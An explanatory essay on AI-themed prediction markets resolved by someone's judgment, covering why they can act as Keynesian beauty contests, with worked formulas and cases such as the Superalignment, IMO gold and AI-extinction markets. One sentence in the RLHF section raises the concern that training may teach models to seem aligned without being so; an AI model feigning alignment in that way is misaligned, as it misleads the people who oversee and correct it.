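# AI prediction markets resolved by judgment, and the charge that they are Keynesian beauty contests

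## What a price measures when a judge decides the payout

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening expects to profit by buying below 60 cents or selling above that. The price therefore settles near the traders' collective estimate, and readers treat it as a probability.

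Many prediction markets pay out on facts that anyone can look up afterwards, such as who won an election, but some markets about artificial intelligence pay out on somebody's judgment. Traders bet on whether an AI is conscious, or on whether researchers have succeeded at alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and these markets rely on judgment because no measurement settles such questions. Critics call them Keynesian beauty contests, objecting that their prices forecast the opinion of the judge or the crowd rather than the truth. The name fits some of these markets much better than others.

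A market's resolution is the decision that closes it and fixes what each share pays, and the resolver is the person, panel, poll or system that makes that decision. On Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market on any question, the resolver is normally the user who wrote the question. Traders there use mana, a play money that they cannot convert to cash. Everyone starts with 1,000 free mana, and a correct share pays one. Creators may use their own judgment, and moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. A user can, for example, run a market on "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" This is a judgment-resolved market, meaning one that depends on the resolver's opinion and not on a public fact or measurement.

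In *Prediction Market FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the usual case for trusting prices, which is that a market must be at least as accurate as the best known expert, or else someone could get rich. If the election forecaster Nate Silver gives the Democrats a 90% chance and their shares cost 30 cents, anyone who trusts Silver will keep buying until the price reaches 90 cents. This works because the vote count determines the payout, so people who trusted the right expert make money. If a judge decides the payout instead, traders will buy only until the price matches the verdict they expect from the judge.

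### Keynes's newspaper contest

The beauty contest comes from John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which compares professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor ignores his own taste and picks the faces he expects the others to like. But the others are doing the same, so he has to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed that some players took the reasoning further still.

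Keynes was explaining the stock market, and he did not think the players were foolish. He pointed out that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. He called forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation" and forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life "enterprise". Whether a trader speculates or practises enterprise depends largely on what the trader gets paid for, and judgment-resolved markets can pay in three different ways.

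The price could measure how traders expect a single judge to rule. Traders have to predict the judge's opinion, but the judge isn't trying to predict anyone else's, so there is no chain of guesses about guesses. Traders are in the same position as a lawyer forecasting a court's ruling.

Another is a poll. Here the trader has to predict what many people will answer, and when the traders themselves do the voting, this is Keynes's contest almost to the letter. (Outsiders with no stake, who simply write down what they think, are closer to a large jury, though the traders must still forecast average opinion instead of the matter itself.)

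The last is the market's own later price, with no outside verdict. Manifold's topic page *Self-resolving* warns that nothing ties the payout of these self-resolving markets to the question, so the price can become completely unrelated to it. The page recommends polls instead, which it describes as imperfect but harder to manipulate.

Strictly speaking, only markets resolved by a poll or by their own price are beauty contests, because only in those do players win by predicting other players. A single judge can turn a market into one by deferring to the price. Suppose a judge with no firm view resolves YES whenever the price is above one half. Traders who expect the price to finish above one half should then buy, and those who expect it to finish below should sell, whatever they think about the question. These trades push the price in the direction traders expect, so either outcome sustains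 itself.

### One judge

For a judge who does not defer, a little algebra shows how much of the truth gets into the price. Let p be the chance that the claim is true. Let s be the chance of a YES verdict if the claim is true, and f the chance of a YES verdict if it is false. A share pays 1 after a YES verdict and 0 otherwise, so its average payout is simply the chance of a YES verdict, and that verdict can come about in two ways: the claim is true and the judge agrees, or the claim is false and the judge errs. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about average winnings, will buy below that figure and sell above it. Leaving aside fees and interest,

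price = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of being true, and the judge gets it right four times in five whether the claim is true or false, so s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. The price is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. If new evidence doubles the chance of truth to 0.60, the price rises only to 0.56. The formula can be rewritten as f + (s − f)·p, so each percentage point of probability moves the price by s − f points, here 0.6 of a point. The price also stays between 0.2 and 0.8, however certain everyone becomes.

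| Judge | s | f | Price if p = 0.30 | Price if p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Right four times in five | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Leans towards YES | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Verdict unrelated to the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the critics' case in its most extreme form. If s = f, p drops out of the formula and the price carries no information about the truth, even with thousands of careful traders.

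A reader who knew s and f could recover p from the price, but usually nobody knows them. A price of 0.38 is consistent with the judge in the example and a 30% chance that the claim is true. It is also consistent with a perfect judge and a 38% chance, or with a 90% chance and a sceptical judge who accepts only 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones (s = 0.4, f = 0.2). Good calibration does not show which of these is right, because calibration is the match between prices and the share of markets that resolve YES, and that share depends on the judge's verdicts. If 38% of the markets priced at 0.38 resolve YES, their calibration is perfect, whatever share of the claims was true.

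So far s and f have been fixed numbers, but they are the trader's own estimates and can change with what the trader knows. Take a market on whether some AI system is conscious, with a judge who counts only behaviour as evidence. A trader studies the system's internal workings and raises their estimate of the chance that it is conscious from 0.30 to 0.60. If the findings also predict what the judge will later see in the system's behaviour, s and f stay the same and the share is worth 0.56, so the trader expects to gain by buying at 0.38. If the judge will never accept the findings, and they predict nothing the judge will accept, the share is still worth 0.38. The trader's s changes instead, and might now be 0.5 (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.38), because the new evidence mainly supports the case in which the system is conscious and the judge misses it.

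Knowledge of the judge, on the other hand, is very profitable. If a trader in the original example learns that the judge is more generous than people think, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the share is now worth 0.55 at p = 0.30. That gain is almost the same as from doubling the chance that the claim is true, even though the trader has learned nothing about the claim.

This is roughly the complaint of aphyer, in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by someone who works in finance. One of aphyer's examples was a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. If hedge funds ever took an interest in it, aphyer wrote, they would be researching how sympathetic the question's author had been to Russia or Ukraine. The author had in fact explained what would happen in a murky case: a two-thirds chance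 that an attack was a false flag, in the author's opinion, might mean a payout of 33%. Traders in that market were forecasting one person's probability. (The formula survives partial payouts of this kind, with s and f as average payouts in place of chances.)

Traders can ask the resolver how a hypothetical case would be decided. One trader replied to aphyer that asking was usually more profitable than trying to guess what the resolver was thinking. Another pointed out that the resolver's answer is then public. A trader who predicts the decision correctly and keeps quiet can therefore make a bigger profit.

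Tighter rules would only partly fix this. A commenter on the same post gave the example of a real-money market on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, about whether the government would forgive student debt. The rules were detailed and looked unambiguous, but they required the forgiveness to come by law or executive order. When debt relief did arrive, it came by neither route, so traders who had been right about the substance lost money. A rigid rule, like a biased person, can have a low s.

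Defenders answer that such cases are rare. In the exchange under aphyer's follow-up, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful* (2024), one of them put disputes at about 5% of markets and thought traders could price in the risk. aphyer replied by imagining a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's stock and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. A stock market built that way would be a poor one. Even when traders price in the risk, it can discourage them from correcting prices. As Alexander notes in the FAQ, a trader who sees a 10% mispricing but fears a 15% chance of a wrong or dishonest resolution will expect to lose 5% by correcting it. The estimate that 5% of markets are disputed also covers markets in general, most of which concern plain facts, whereas a market on whether a machine is conscious depends on the judge's discretion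 from the start.

### Many judges

Polling a crowd cancels out some of the quirks of individual judges. But basing the payout on average opinion introduces a different distortion, even if nobody is biased or stupid.

Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, give a short derivation. Everyone sees a public signal y about some unknown quantity, and each trader also has a private signal x that the others cannot see. The trader's best estimate is a weighted average, (1 − w)·y + w·x, where w is the weight that the private signal deserves given its reliability. Now ask the same trader to forecast the average of everyone's estimates. The public part is easy, as all the others have seen y too and give it weight 1 − w. The remaining part depends on their private signals, whose errors cancel in a large crowd and leave the true value. The trader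 does not know the true value, and the best available guess at it is again (1 − w)·y + w·x. Putting that guess in gives

(1 − w)·y + w·[(1 − w)·y + w·x] = (1 − w²)·y + w²·x.

The private signal now has weight w². If w was one half, it has dropped to one quarter.

If the public signal is 40, a trader's private signal is 80, and the two are equally reliable, the trader estimates the truth at 60. The trader expects the average answer to be 50, and expects people's average guess of that average to be 45. Each of Keynes's further degrees multiplies the weight on the private signal by w, here one half, so the answer moves closer to the public signal.

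A price that depends on average opinion loses private information and also magnifies public mistakes. In a large crowd, errors in private signals cancel out, but everyone shares an error in the public signal, so it stays in the average. If a widely read essay or a famous forecaster's number is wrong, the price will move further toward the mistake than the traders' own beliefs do.

Real voters presumably care partly about the truth, and Morris and Shin (2002) model this mix of motives in *Social Value of Public Information*. Their players lose points for being far from the truth and for being far from one another, and a number r, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on matching the others. When the public and private signals are equally reliable, players in equilibrium give the private one a weight of (1 − r)/(2 − r). That is one half if they care only about the truth, one third if the two motives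 weigh the same, and one eleventh at r = 0.9. Morris and Shin stress that the players are fully rational. The wish to match the others does no harm when the truth is common knowledge, because everyone then picks it, but it does harm when some people have information that others lack.

### Truth as the place to meet

Alexander (2021), in *Mantic Monday 11/1/21*, sets out the case for beauty contests before attacking them. He describes an idea he heard at a meetup for a forecasting tournament on whether nuclear war will destroy civilization by 2100. An ordinary bet is useless for this question, since few people care how much money they will have in eighty years and nobody can collect if civilization has ended. Instead, the organisers put forecasters into isolated teams, ask each team to predict what the others will guess, and give a prize to whoever comes closest to the average. Because the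 teams cannot talk, they need an obvious answer to converge on, and the most obvious is the right one. Alexander adds that a probability is, in a sense, what a smart person with certain information should estimate, so asking a team what equally smart and informed people will say amounts to asking for its own probability.

He objects that the teams could also converge on "one thousand" simply because it is a round number, although he thinks that mixing in one hired expert's independent guess would probably prevent that. He worries more that teams are penalized for knowing more than the others. A team that finds a clever new argument about nuclear war, and doubts that the other teams will find it, does best to ignore it. Someone who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war tomorrow should not act on the news, whereas in a prediction market that person should buy as many shares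 as possible.

This is an extreme case of the shrinking weight on private information, and it shows where the argument for beauty contests holds. Alexander's defence assumes that forecasters are equally smart and have the same information, so nobody has private evidence to suppress and the truth is a good answer to converge on. He therefore thinks the scheme could work in a closed tournament among savvy forecasters, but not in an open one, where entrants would have to guess what the least able among them will say.

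The contrast with prediction markets holds only if the resolver will learn the answer. A trader who overhears war plans can profit in an ordinary market because the resolver will know whether the missiles were launched. In a market on machine consciousness, a trader with a decisive private insight profits only if the judge comes to agree with it before the market resolves. A single stubborn judge can make better-informed traders lose money as effectively as a crowd can.

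### Somebody decides every market

The defenders' broadest reply is that these problems aren't peculiar to odd questions about AI, because a person has to settle factual markets too. In his January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column, Alexander discusses a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out of power in Iran. Its rules covered his being unable to fulfil his duties, and Alexander asks what would happen if Khamenei got stuck in a lift for half an hour and missed a key meeting. On Kalshi, a staff member would decide. With thousands of markets resolving each month, some are bound to depend on cases like this.

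In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific disputes, with paid judges to settle the bets. "Any incentive mechanism must pick some arbiter of quality," Hanson wrote, and subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard for the alternatives to handle. Peer review, too, rests on the opinions of a few people, who risk nothing by being wrong. Hanson left it to philosophers to decide whether the opinion people would reach after unlimited study is really the truth, but said it was hard to think of a better estimate to reward.

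This seems right but incomplete. It shifts the argument from whether a judge is involved to how closely the verdicts follow the truth, as measured by s − f. In an election market this gap is close to 1, and the man in the lift barely reduces it. In a market on consciousness nobody can measure the gap, because that would require past verdicts whose correct answers are known.

Hanson suggested a partial check. If two markets on the same claim have different judges and their prices stay apart, traders evidently expect at least one of the judges to be biased. The check fails when the judges share a bias, because the prices will then agree. Competition for traders is another safeguard. Manifold Markets argued on an early version of its "about" page that traders would flock to creators with good judgment. They probably do when the facts come out later. Otherwise, traders can reward a judge only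 for verdicts they already found reasonable, so a judge who wants to keep those traders has a motive to side with the majority. That kind of deference turns a single judge's market into a beauty contest. Hanson was optimistic that opinions would converge on most scientific questions, but he thought it was harder to tell whether they ever would on religion, morals and the nature of consciousness.

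## Who decides AI questions, and how

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. Several prediction markets soon opened on whether the team would succeed, each with a different judge.

The user who opened Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* was also its judge, and 163 people traded. The creator admitted that the criteria were subjective and promised not to bet. To count, a breakthrough had to be about as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. The creator listed examples, such as finding the circuit that GPT-3 uses to add numbers, and would judge other results on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

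Traders disagreed about how big a breakthrough this required. One would have bet YES based on the title alone, but thought the comparison with the Transformer made YES very hard to reach. Another thought the addition example set too low a standard, because it would impress people who study the inner workings of networks but the wider alignment community wouldn't call it a breakthrough. To make much use of news about OpenAI's research, a trader first had to guess whether the creator would go by the comparison or the examples.

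Nobody found out, because OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The rules also required the market to resolve NO if the team dissolved first, and it resolved NO on 17 May. Traders had therefore been forecasting, in large part, how long OpenAI would keep the team together, whether they realised it or not.

A second market, Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, had 108 traders. Its judge, Yudkowsky, is a researcher who has long argued that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, and one trader could not think of an uncertain market that deserved a lower percentage. Another trader asked whether Yudkowsky's or OpenAI's idea of the core challenges counted, and the creator said Yudkowsky's. The trader replied that the market should perhaps resolve NO already, because the rules also allowed a NO if the team pursued a direction unlikely to lead to a solution,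 and Yudkowsky might well think it was doing so. The creator declined, explaining that the clause was meant for a team that gave up working on alignment.

The market's title named Yudkowsky, but someone else was interpreting his views. When the team broke up, the creator wanted to hear from Yudkowsky directly but settled for something he had retweeted. The creator resolved the market NO on 20 May and invited Yudkowsky to object.

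Some questions also let OpenAI judge its own success. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* is on a forecasting site where users submit probabilities instead of trading. In June 2026, they put the chance of such an announcement by 30 June 2027 at 1%. An announcement is easy to verify, but a company has its own reasons for making or withholding one. The rules of Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* make a payout on a casual boast less likely. If OpenAI plans to have AI researchers align their own successors, its leaders must unanimously declare at least 95% confidence that the plan will work. The market would still pay out if those leaders were sincere but mistaken.

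### Experts, polls and a chatbot

When a question has no obvious judge, its creator often relies on expert opinion. In Manifold's *How will competing views of AI identity*, traders bet on which part of an AI system researchers will treat as "the AI" in 2030: a single running copy (the instance), the trained network (the weights) or the character it presents (the persona). The creator will review the research and split the payout roughly as they imagine the top thirty or so experts would vote, but doesn't plan to poll them. In May 2026 the market had one trader, and the prices were 32%, 37% and 32%, close to the even split that a person with no information would give. With more traders, the prices would still be forecasts of the creator's guess about the experts' opinions.

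Manifold's *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?* resolves YES if a reputable institution or a peer-reviewed journal publishes a declaration that computers should be considered conscious, signed by at least ten people who each have a relevant PhD, a research post and peer-reviewed work. Twelve people had traded on it by September 2025, when the price was 60%.

This leaves the judge with little to decide, because counting ten signatures is easy. But ten is a tiny fraction of the world's neuroscientists, AI researchers and philosophers of mind, and the creator told traders that signatures against machine consciousness would not matter. A small group of enthusiasts could therefore produce a YES even if no computer is conscious, which means that f, the chance of a YES verdict when the claim is false, is high in the price formula. The 60% is best read as the chance that ten qualified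 people will sign within 25 years.

Polls bring in more people, though not necessarily better-informed ones. Manifold's *Is RLHF good for AI safety?* concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF makes models more useful and better behaved, but it may also teach them to seem aligned without being so. The market was to resolve by a majority vote of Manifold users at the end of 2025. That October, it had 41 traders and a price of 40%.

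That 40% is the chance that more than half of the voters will say RLHF is good, not the share of users who think so. If traders were sure that 45% would vote yes, the price would be close to zero, even though opinion was almost evenly divided. The traders could also vote in the poll, as in Keynes's contest, so anyone holding shares had a reason to vote for their own side. One commenter, surprised to see the price rise to 47%, wondered how far a Manifold poll would differ from the true impact of RLHF. A more basic problem is that in June 2026 Accrue's *Ace*, a page that tracks this creator's markets, still listed the market as closed but unresolved, with the price at 40%.

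A chatbot can at least answer on time. On 31 December 2026, the creator of Manifold's *Prediction markets advocated as system architecture in 2026?* will ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether any of twenty prominent technology figures advocated prediction markets as an engineering tool that year. Six people had traded by April, when the price was 16%. Traders have an unusual advantage here, because they can put the same question to the judge beforehand. The creator had already tried it, and Grok answered that it had found no evidence. But traders can't rehearse with whatever version of Grok is running on the last day of the year, and a failed search counts the same as a true negative. (Musk is also one of the twenty people on the list.)

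### Voting with a stake

Polymarket, a large exchange where people bet with cryptocurrency, settles its markets by a vote among holders of a token called UMA. Voters stake their tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit them to the winners. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander calls this a Keynesian beauty contest, meaning that voters gain by predicting how others will vote.

Let q be the chance that YES wins the vote. Suppose a voter gains g by being on the winning side and loses L by being on the losing side, whichever side that is. Then, on average,

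- voting YES is worth q·g − (1 − q)·L
- voting NO is worth (1 − q)·g − q·L.

The first minus the second is (2q − 1)(g + L), which is positive whenever q is above one half. A voter who cares only about the stake should therefore vote for the likely winner, and the truth matters to that voter only if it affects how other people vote.

Alexander thinks token-holders usually vote for the true outcome, since it is the obvious answer to coordinate on. If someone buys up tokens to force a false verdict, honest voters can profit by outvoting them. Token-holders also want traders to keep trusting the system, because the token loses value if traders stop.

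He describes one breakdown, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February 2025 didn't count. In March a group of YES holders tried again when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee turned up and recommended NO. Voters almost always follow such recommendations, but this one came too late for them to switch. The staff didn't want to spoil their record of backing the winning side, so they changed their recommendation to YES. The final vote was 99% YES, which made a disputed case look clear.

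Most of the other disputes Alexander lists came from ambiguous rules. He argues that a busy exchange is bound to have a few disputes, which is a reasonable defence of an exchange that deals mostly in sport and politics. But strangers voting on whether an AI is conscious could not count on one another to see the correct answer, and they might most naturally converge on a hint from the exchange's staff.

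### The gold medal

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned this into a market, which attracted about 2,900 traders. Although the question sounds factual, the market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

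The two men had described different events. Christiano was predicting that an AI built before the contest would win gold at it, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. When traders pointed this out, the market's creator confirmed on Manifold that either man's judgment would be enough to resolve the market, even if the other disagreed.

Early in 2025, with the price above 80%, two traders argued on Manifold about whether it should count if OpenAI's o3 models solved the 2024 problems. One thought it should, as long as the models had never seen the problems. The other, who had just bought 10,000 mana of NO, thought it should not, because the models had been built after that contest. They disagreed about the rules, so new evidence about o3's mathematical ability could not have settled the argument. Christiano eventually said he would judge only by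 the 2025 contest.

Another trader on Manifold worried that by December every model would have trained on the 2025 problems, and that some company would claim to have filtered them out. The trader was not confident that both men would reject such a claim, and called the market biased towards YES because only one of them had to accept it. Manifold itself had launched a version of the market with cash prizes and then closed it, saying the criteria were "not really good enough".

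Christiano later published detailed terms. He would give no partial credit, and the AI would get 4.5 hours for each day's problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If the grading was really uncertain, he would resolve the market to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. He said several times that he doubted a particular complication would come up. He conceded that the market would probably resolve YES if Yudkowsky claimed victory on looser terms.

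On 12 July 2025, shortly before the exams, the price was 45%. Google and OpenAI then announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said its model had sat two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). The price jumped to 93%, and people who had bought YES profited. A commenter under Christiano's original post thought Yudkowsky had more or less won, but still did not think the result counted yet by the standards of the bet.

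On Polymarket, YES shares on the same feat ended up worth almost nothing. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a record of that contract's trades, shows that about a million dollars changed hands and that a NO share cost 99.9 cents in the last trades. The contract's title was much like Manifold's, but its rules required one of two named prize projects to show that an AI had won its challenge. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open-sourced before the contest, a condition that Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2021. Someone who correctly forecast AI's progress in mathematics could therefore have made money on Manifold and lost their whole stake on Polymarket.

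### Repairs

More precise rules would have prevented some of this. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had 216 traders and a price of 52% before the contest, excluded earlier olympiads and barred internet access. It also required reliable publications to report the result within a month, to reduce the risk that a model had trained on the solutions. These rules dealt with the o3 argument and most of the worry about December, but traders noticed that they didn't cover whether the AI could make many attempts at each problem. One trader reasoned that a billion attempts would be fine for formal proofs, which a computer can check, but that human graders would read only one informal proof.

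A related market shows how the judge ends up deciding cases that the rules didn't foresee. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had 35 traders, and its creator resolved it NO on 29 July because public models had scored far below gold in an independent evaluation. A trader objected, citing a new paper that reported better results with clever prompting. The creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints, and compared this to pasting in the solutions. The creator also promised that if someone found a prompting strategy that won gold on the 2025 problems and did about as well on the 2026 ones, every YES bettor would receive twice what they would have won. A guarantee like this gives the judge something to lose by being wrong, but it only works if a later test can expose the mistake, and no such test is in sight for machine consciousness.

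Precise rules have drawbacks too, as Kalshi's student debt market showed. Alexander gives another example from the same exchange, a market on how many people watched the Oscars. The rules called for the figure published by a major news source, and the *New York Times* printed a preliminary number without labeling it as such. The next day it printed the correct, higher number, but Kalshi paid out on the first one.

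Alexander's favourite suggestion is to have language models write the rules, since they can list pages of edge cases. Something similar has already happened on a small scale in the conscious-computer market. A trader asked whether one unqualified signature would invalidate a declaration signed by a hundred experts, and pasted in ChatGPT's analysis of the ambiguity. The creator fixed the wording. The rules are now clear about who may sign, but this change didn't make ten signatures any better as evidence of consciousness.

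Judges can also promise not to bet, which removes the most obvious motive for a dishonest verdict. In Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should*, 22 people bet on whether the creator would decide that the AI safety field should focus on aligning AI systems that do AI research. With the price at 52% in January 2025, the creator sold some YES shares, promised not to trade, and took a few weeks to think. The market's later Manifold page shows that it resolved NO on 21 January. Selling was the decent thing to do, but selling YES shares just before ruling also gives traders a hint. A judge with no money at stake can still be biased or mistaken.

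Naming the judge in the title, as in the Yudkowsky market, tells readers whose opinion traders are forecasting, but it doesn't improve the verdict. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, defended named judges in discussing a market on the 2023 explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza. That market relied on one user's assessment of the evidence, which the reader thought was fine because traders can form a view on whether the user is fair. The reader did object, however, that the market would pay out on what informed observers considered likely rather than on what had happened. On consciousness, though, traders could learn from a judge's past rulings only whether the judge is consistent.

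Panels are more promising, though their results depend heavily on the voting rule. The table is calculated for judges who are each right four times in five, whether the claim is true or false, and whose mistakes are independent. As before, s is the chance of a YES verdict on a true claim. The last column gives the price when the claim has a 30% chance of being true.

| Who must say YES | s | f | s − f | Price if p = 0.30 |
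|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| At least two of three | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The trader who called the IMO market biased towards YES had a point. Letting either of two judges say YES raises the price from 0.38 to 0.54 even though nobody's view of the claim has changed, and the price responds to new evidence no better than with one judge. Requiring a majority of three judges biases the price less and makes it respond better to new evidence. The gain disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, as experts often do when they have read the same papers and talk to one another.

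Judges can also act in sequence. Manifold's *Will OpenAI + an AI alignment organization announce a major breakthrough*, which had 275 traders, provided for polls if people disputed whether something was a breakthrough, and for a third-party judge if they disputed the polls. If that failed too, the rules allowed for a 50% payout. The market resolved NO on 2 January 2025. A 50% payout reflects the lack of a clear answer, but it also gives traders who expect a deadlock a reason to push the price towards 50%.

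### What a good track record covers

Manifold says in a notice on its pages that its forecasts are "on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability". But it can only measure calibration, which compares prices with verdicts rather than with the truth. It also says it beat every other prediction market platform on the 2022 US midterm elections. Votes settled those markets, so this is good evidence of its traders' skill, but it is no evidence that a user's verdict on AI identity will be right.

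Calibration reveals little about a market's resolution rules, as the two olympiad markets show. Manifold's price went to 93% and Polymarket's to 0.1% on what most readers would call the same event. Both sites could still be perfectly calibrated, because each price was a forecast of how the question would resolve under that site's own rules.

A predictable judge can make a site's accuracy record look better. If a judge rejected every claim of machine consciousness regardless of the evidence, traders would learn to price all such markets near zero, and their forecasts would look very accurate even if half the machines were conscious. A fairer but less predictable judge would lead to prices nearer the middle and a worse accuracy score. Markets that never resolve don't enter the record, so the RLHF poll market's 40% can't hurt anyone's score unless someone settles the market.

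## Markets on doom and the distant future

James Dillard runs a Manifold market called *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100*. In June 2026 it had 814 traders and a price of 14%. Traders who bought YES can't collect their winnings if they are right, because they will be dead.

If the claim is that everyone dies, a YES share never pays anything its owner can spend, so s and f, the average payouts in the price formula, are both zero. The share is worthless to a trader who cares only about winnings, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. A NO share pays out in every future where the trader is alive to spend the mana, and mana kept out of the market would be worthless after extinction too. If waiting involved no loss, such a trader should buy NO at any price below 1, which would push YES down almost to zero.

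*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing Manifold and Metaculus forecasts, argues that YES can never win and that real money would not help. There are a few odd exceptions. For example, the creator of a Manifold market on human extinction before 2030 pointed out that its rules count only biological humans, so YES holders could collect if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers. But the creator also thought that a prediction market's incentives, normally its great strength, work against accuracy on questions like this.

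Since the price isn't near zero, people must be buying YES for other reasons. Some may hope to sell at a higher price. Others may want to draw attention to the danger or report what they believe, as they would in a survey. Nobody can tell from the price how much of the buying comes from each motive.

### The cost of waiting

NO holders can collect, but only after a long wait. A NO share bought at 0.85 that pays 1 earns about 4.1% a year if the market resolves in four years. If the market resolves in 2100, 74 years from now, the share earns about 0.22% a year.

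A trader who could make 5% a year on other bets would pay only 0.027 today for a certain payment of 1 in 2100. That trader would buy NO and hold it only if the YES price was above 97%. Nobody interested only in the payout would buy YES at any price. So when the YES price is anywhere between almost zero and 97%, a trader can't expect to profit by correcting it and waiting for the result.

Reselling the share is much more attractive than holding it until the market resolves. If the NO share rises from 0.85 to 0.88 next month, the trader can sell it for a gain of 3.5%, about as much as from holding it for sixteen years. The trader's return then depends on what other people will pay next month, which was Keynes's point about speculation.

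Manifold introduced loans largely to deal with this problem, according to traders discussing *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026). *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that each day traders receive an interest-free loan of 1% of whatever part of their stake is still tied up, which they repay when the market resolves. They have about 63% of the stake back after 100 days and 97% after a year.

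The same essay argues that loans don't help much. Its example is a fair bet of 100 mana on a coin flip a week away, made by someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet costs that person the equivalent of 6.8 mana without loans and 6.6 with them. But a week is too short for loans to make much difference. If the trader with the 5% alternative is certain that NO will win in 2100, paying 0.85 for the share without loans loses 0.82 in today's terms. With loans, waiting for the stake to come back costs only about 0.011, but the profit of 0.15 in 2100 is worth just 0.004 today, which leaves a loss of less than a hundredth of a mana. Loans remove nearly all of the penalty for betting on the distant future, but this trader still has no reason to bet.

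The loans still exist in reduced form. A user commenting on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) remembered a daily rate of 4% that had since dropped to 1.5% and then 1%. In January 2026, Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) announced additional loans that charge interest. The site also tried paying traders 5% a year on their positions, but soon stopped, partly because people were creating fake markets to collect it. By April, Manifold's *FAQ* listed free daily loans for all users, with limits. Users without a paid subscription can borrow up to their equity (the value of their portfolio minus existing loans) in total, and up to 5% of their equity on any one market.

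The total limit partly defeats the purpose. Someone who borrows against a position that closes in 2100 uses up borrowing capacity for decades, and one trader on Manifold complained that a total cap without interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets". A commenter on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* doubted that returns were the main obstacle. The commenter thought people avoid distant questions because they get no feedback and can't be sure that Manifold will be around in 2029.

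### Yudkowsky's "okay outcome" market

If a market covers only futures in which people survive, whichever side wins can collect, and the only remaining problem is the wait. One example is Yudkowsky's Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on why the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) went well. In March 2026 the market had 559 traders and a closing date in 2200. The leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then teaching it to be unfailingly nice. Another answer, at 15%, was that alignment is less difficult and dangerous than Yudkowsky predicts.

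These prices are conditional on a good outcome, so they add up to about 100% no matter how likely a good outcome is. In a related warning, Yudkowsky told traders that splitting "things turn out okay" into fifteen stories can make it sound more probable than it is.

The rules define an outcome as okay if existing humans escape death and other awful fates, and the future achieves at least 20% of the value that the best possible use of superintelligence could have produced. Readers of *Arguably the most important topic*, the LessWrong post that announced the market, asked why 20% was okay and 0.00002% was not, since even the smaller share might mean a flourishing civilization across many galaxies. Yudkowsky called the threshold "arbitrary and personal". A future judge would have to estimate the value of the best possible future, decide whether the actual one had reached 20% of it, and choose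 which explanation deserved the credit.

Traders today don't need to predict that verdict. In the comments on Manifold, one trader called an answer's price "way too high but it's a keynesian beauty contest". Another seemed instead to be reporting in good faith, having bought an answer up from 1% to 8% because they found the philosophical case for it plausible. When another trader advised a user called Krantz to sell and put the mana into something that would resolve sooner, Krantz declined, explaining that the main purpose of these bets was to convey information to people with influence over research. Another trader noticed that, according to the site, 3 mana would move one answer from 0% to 10%.

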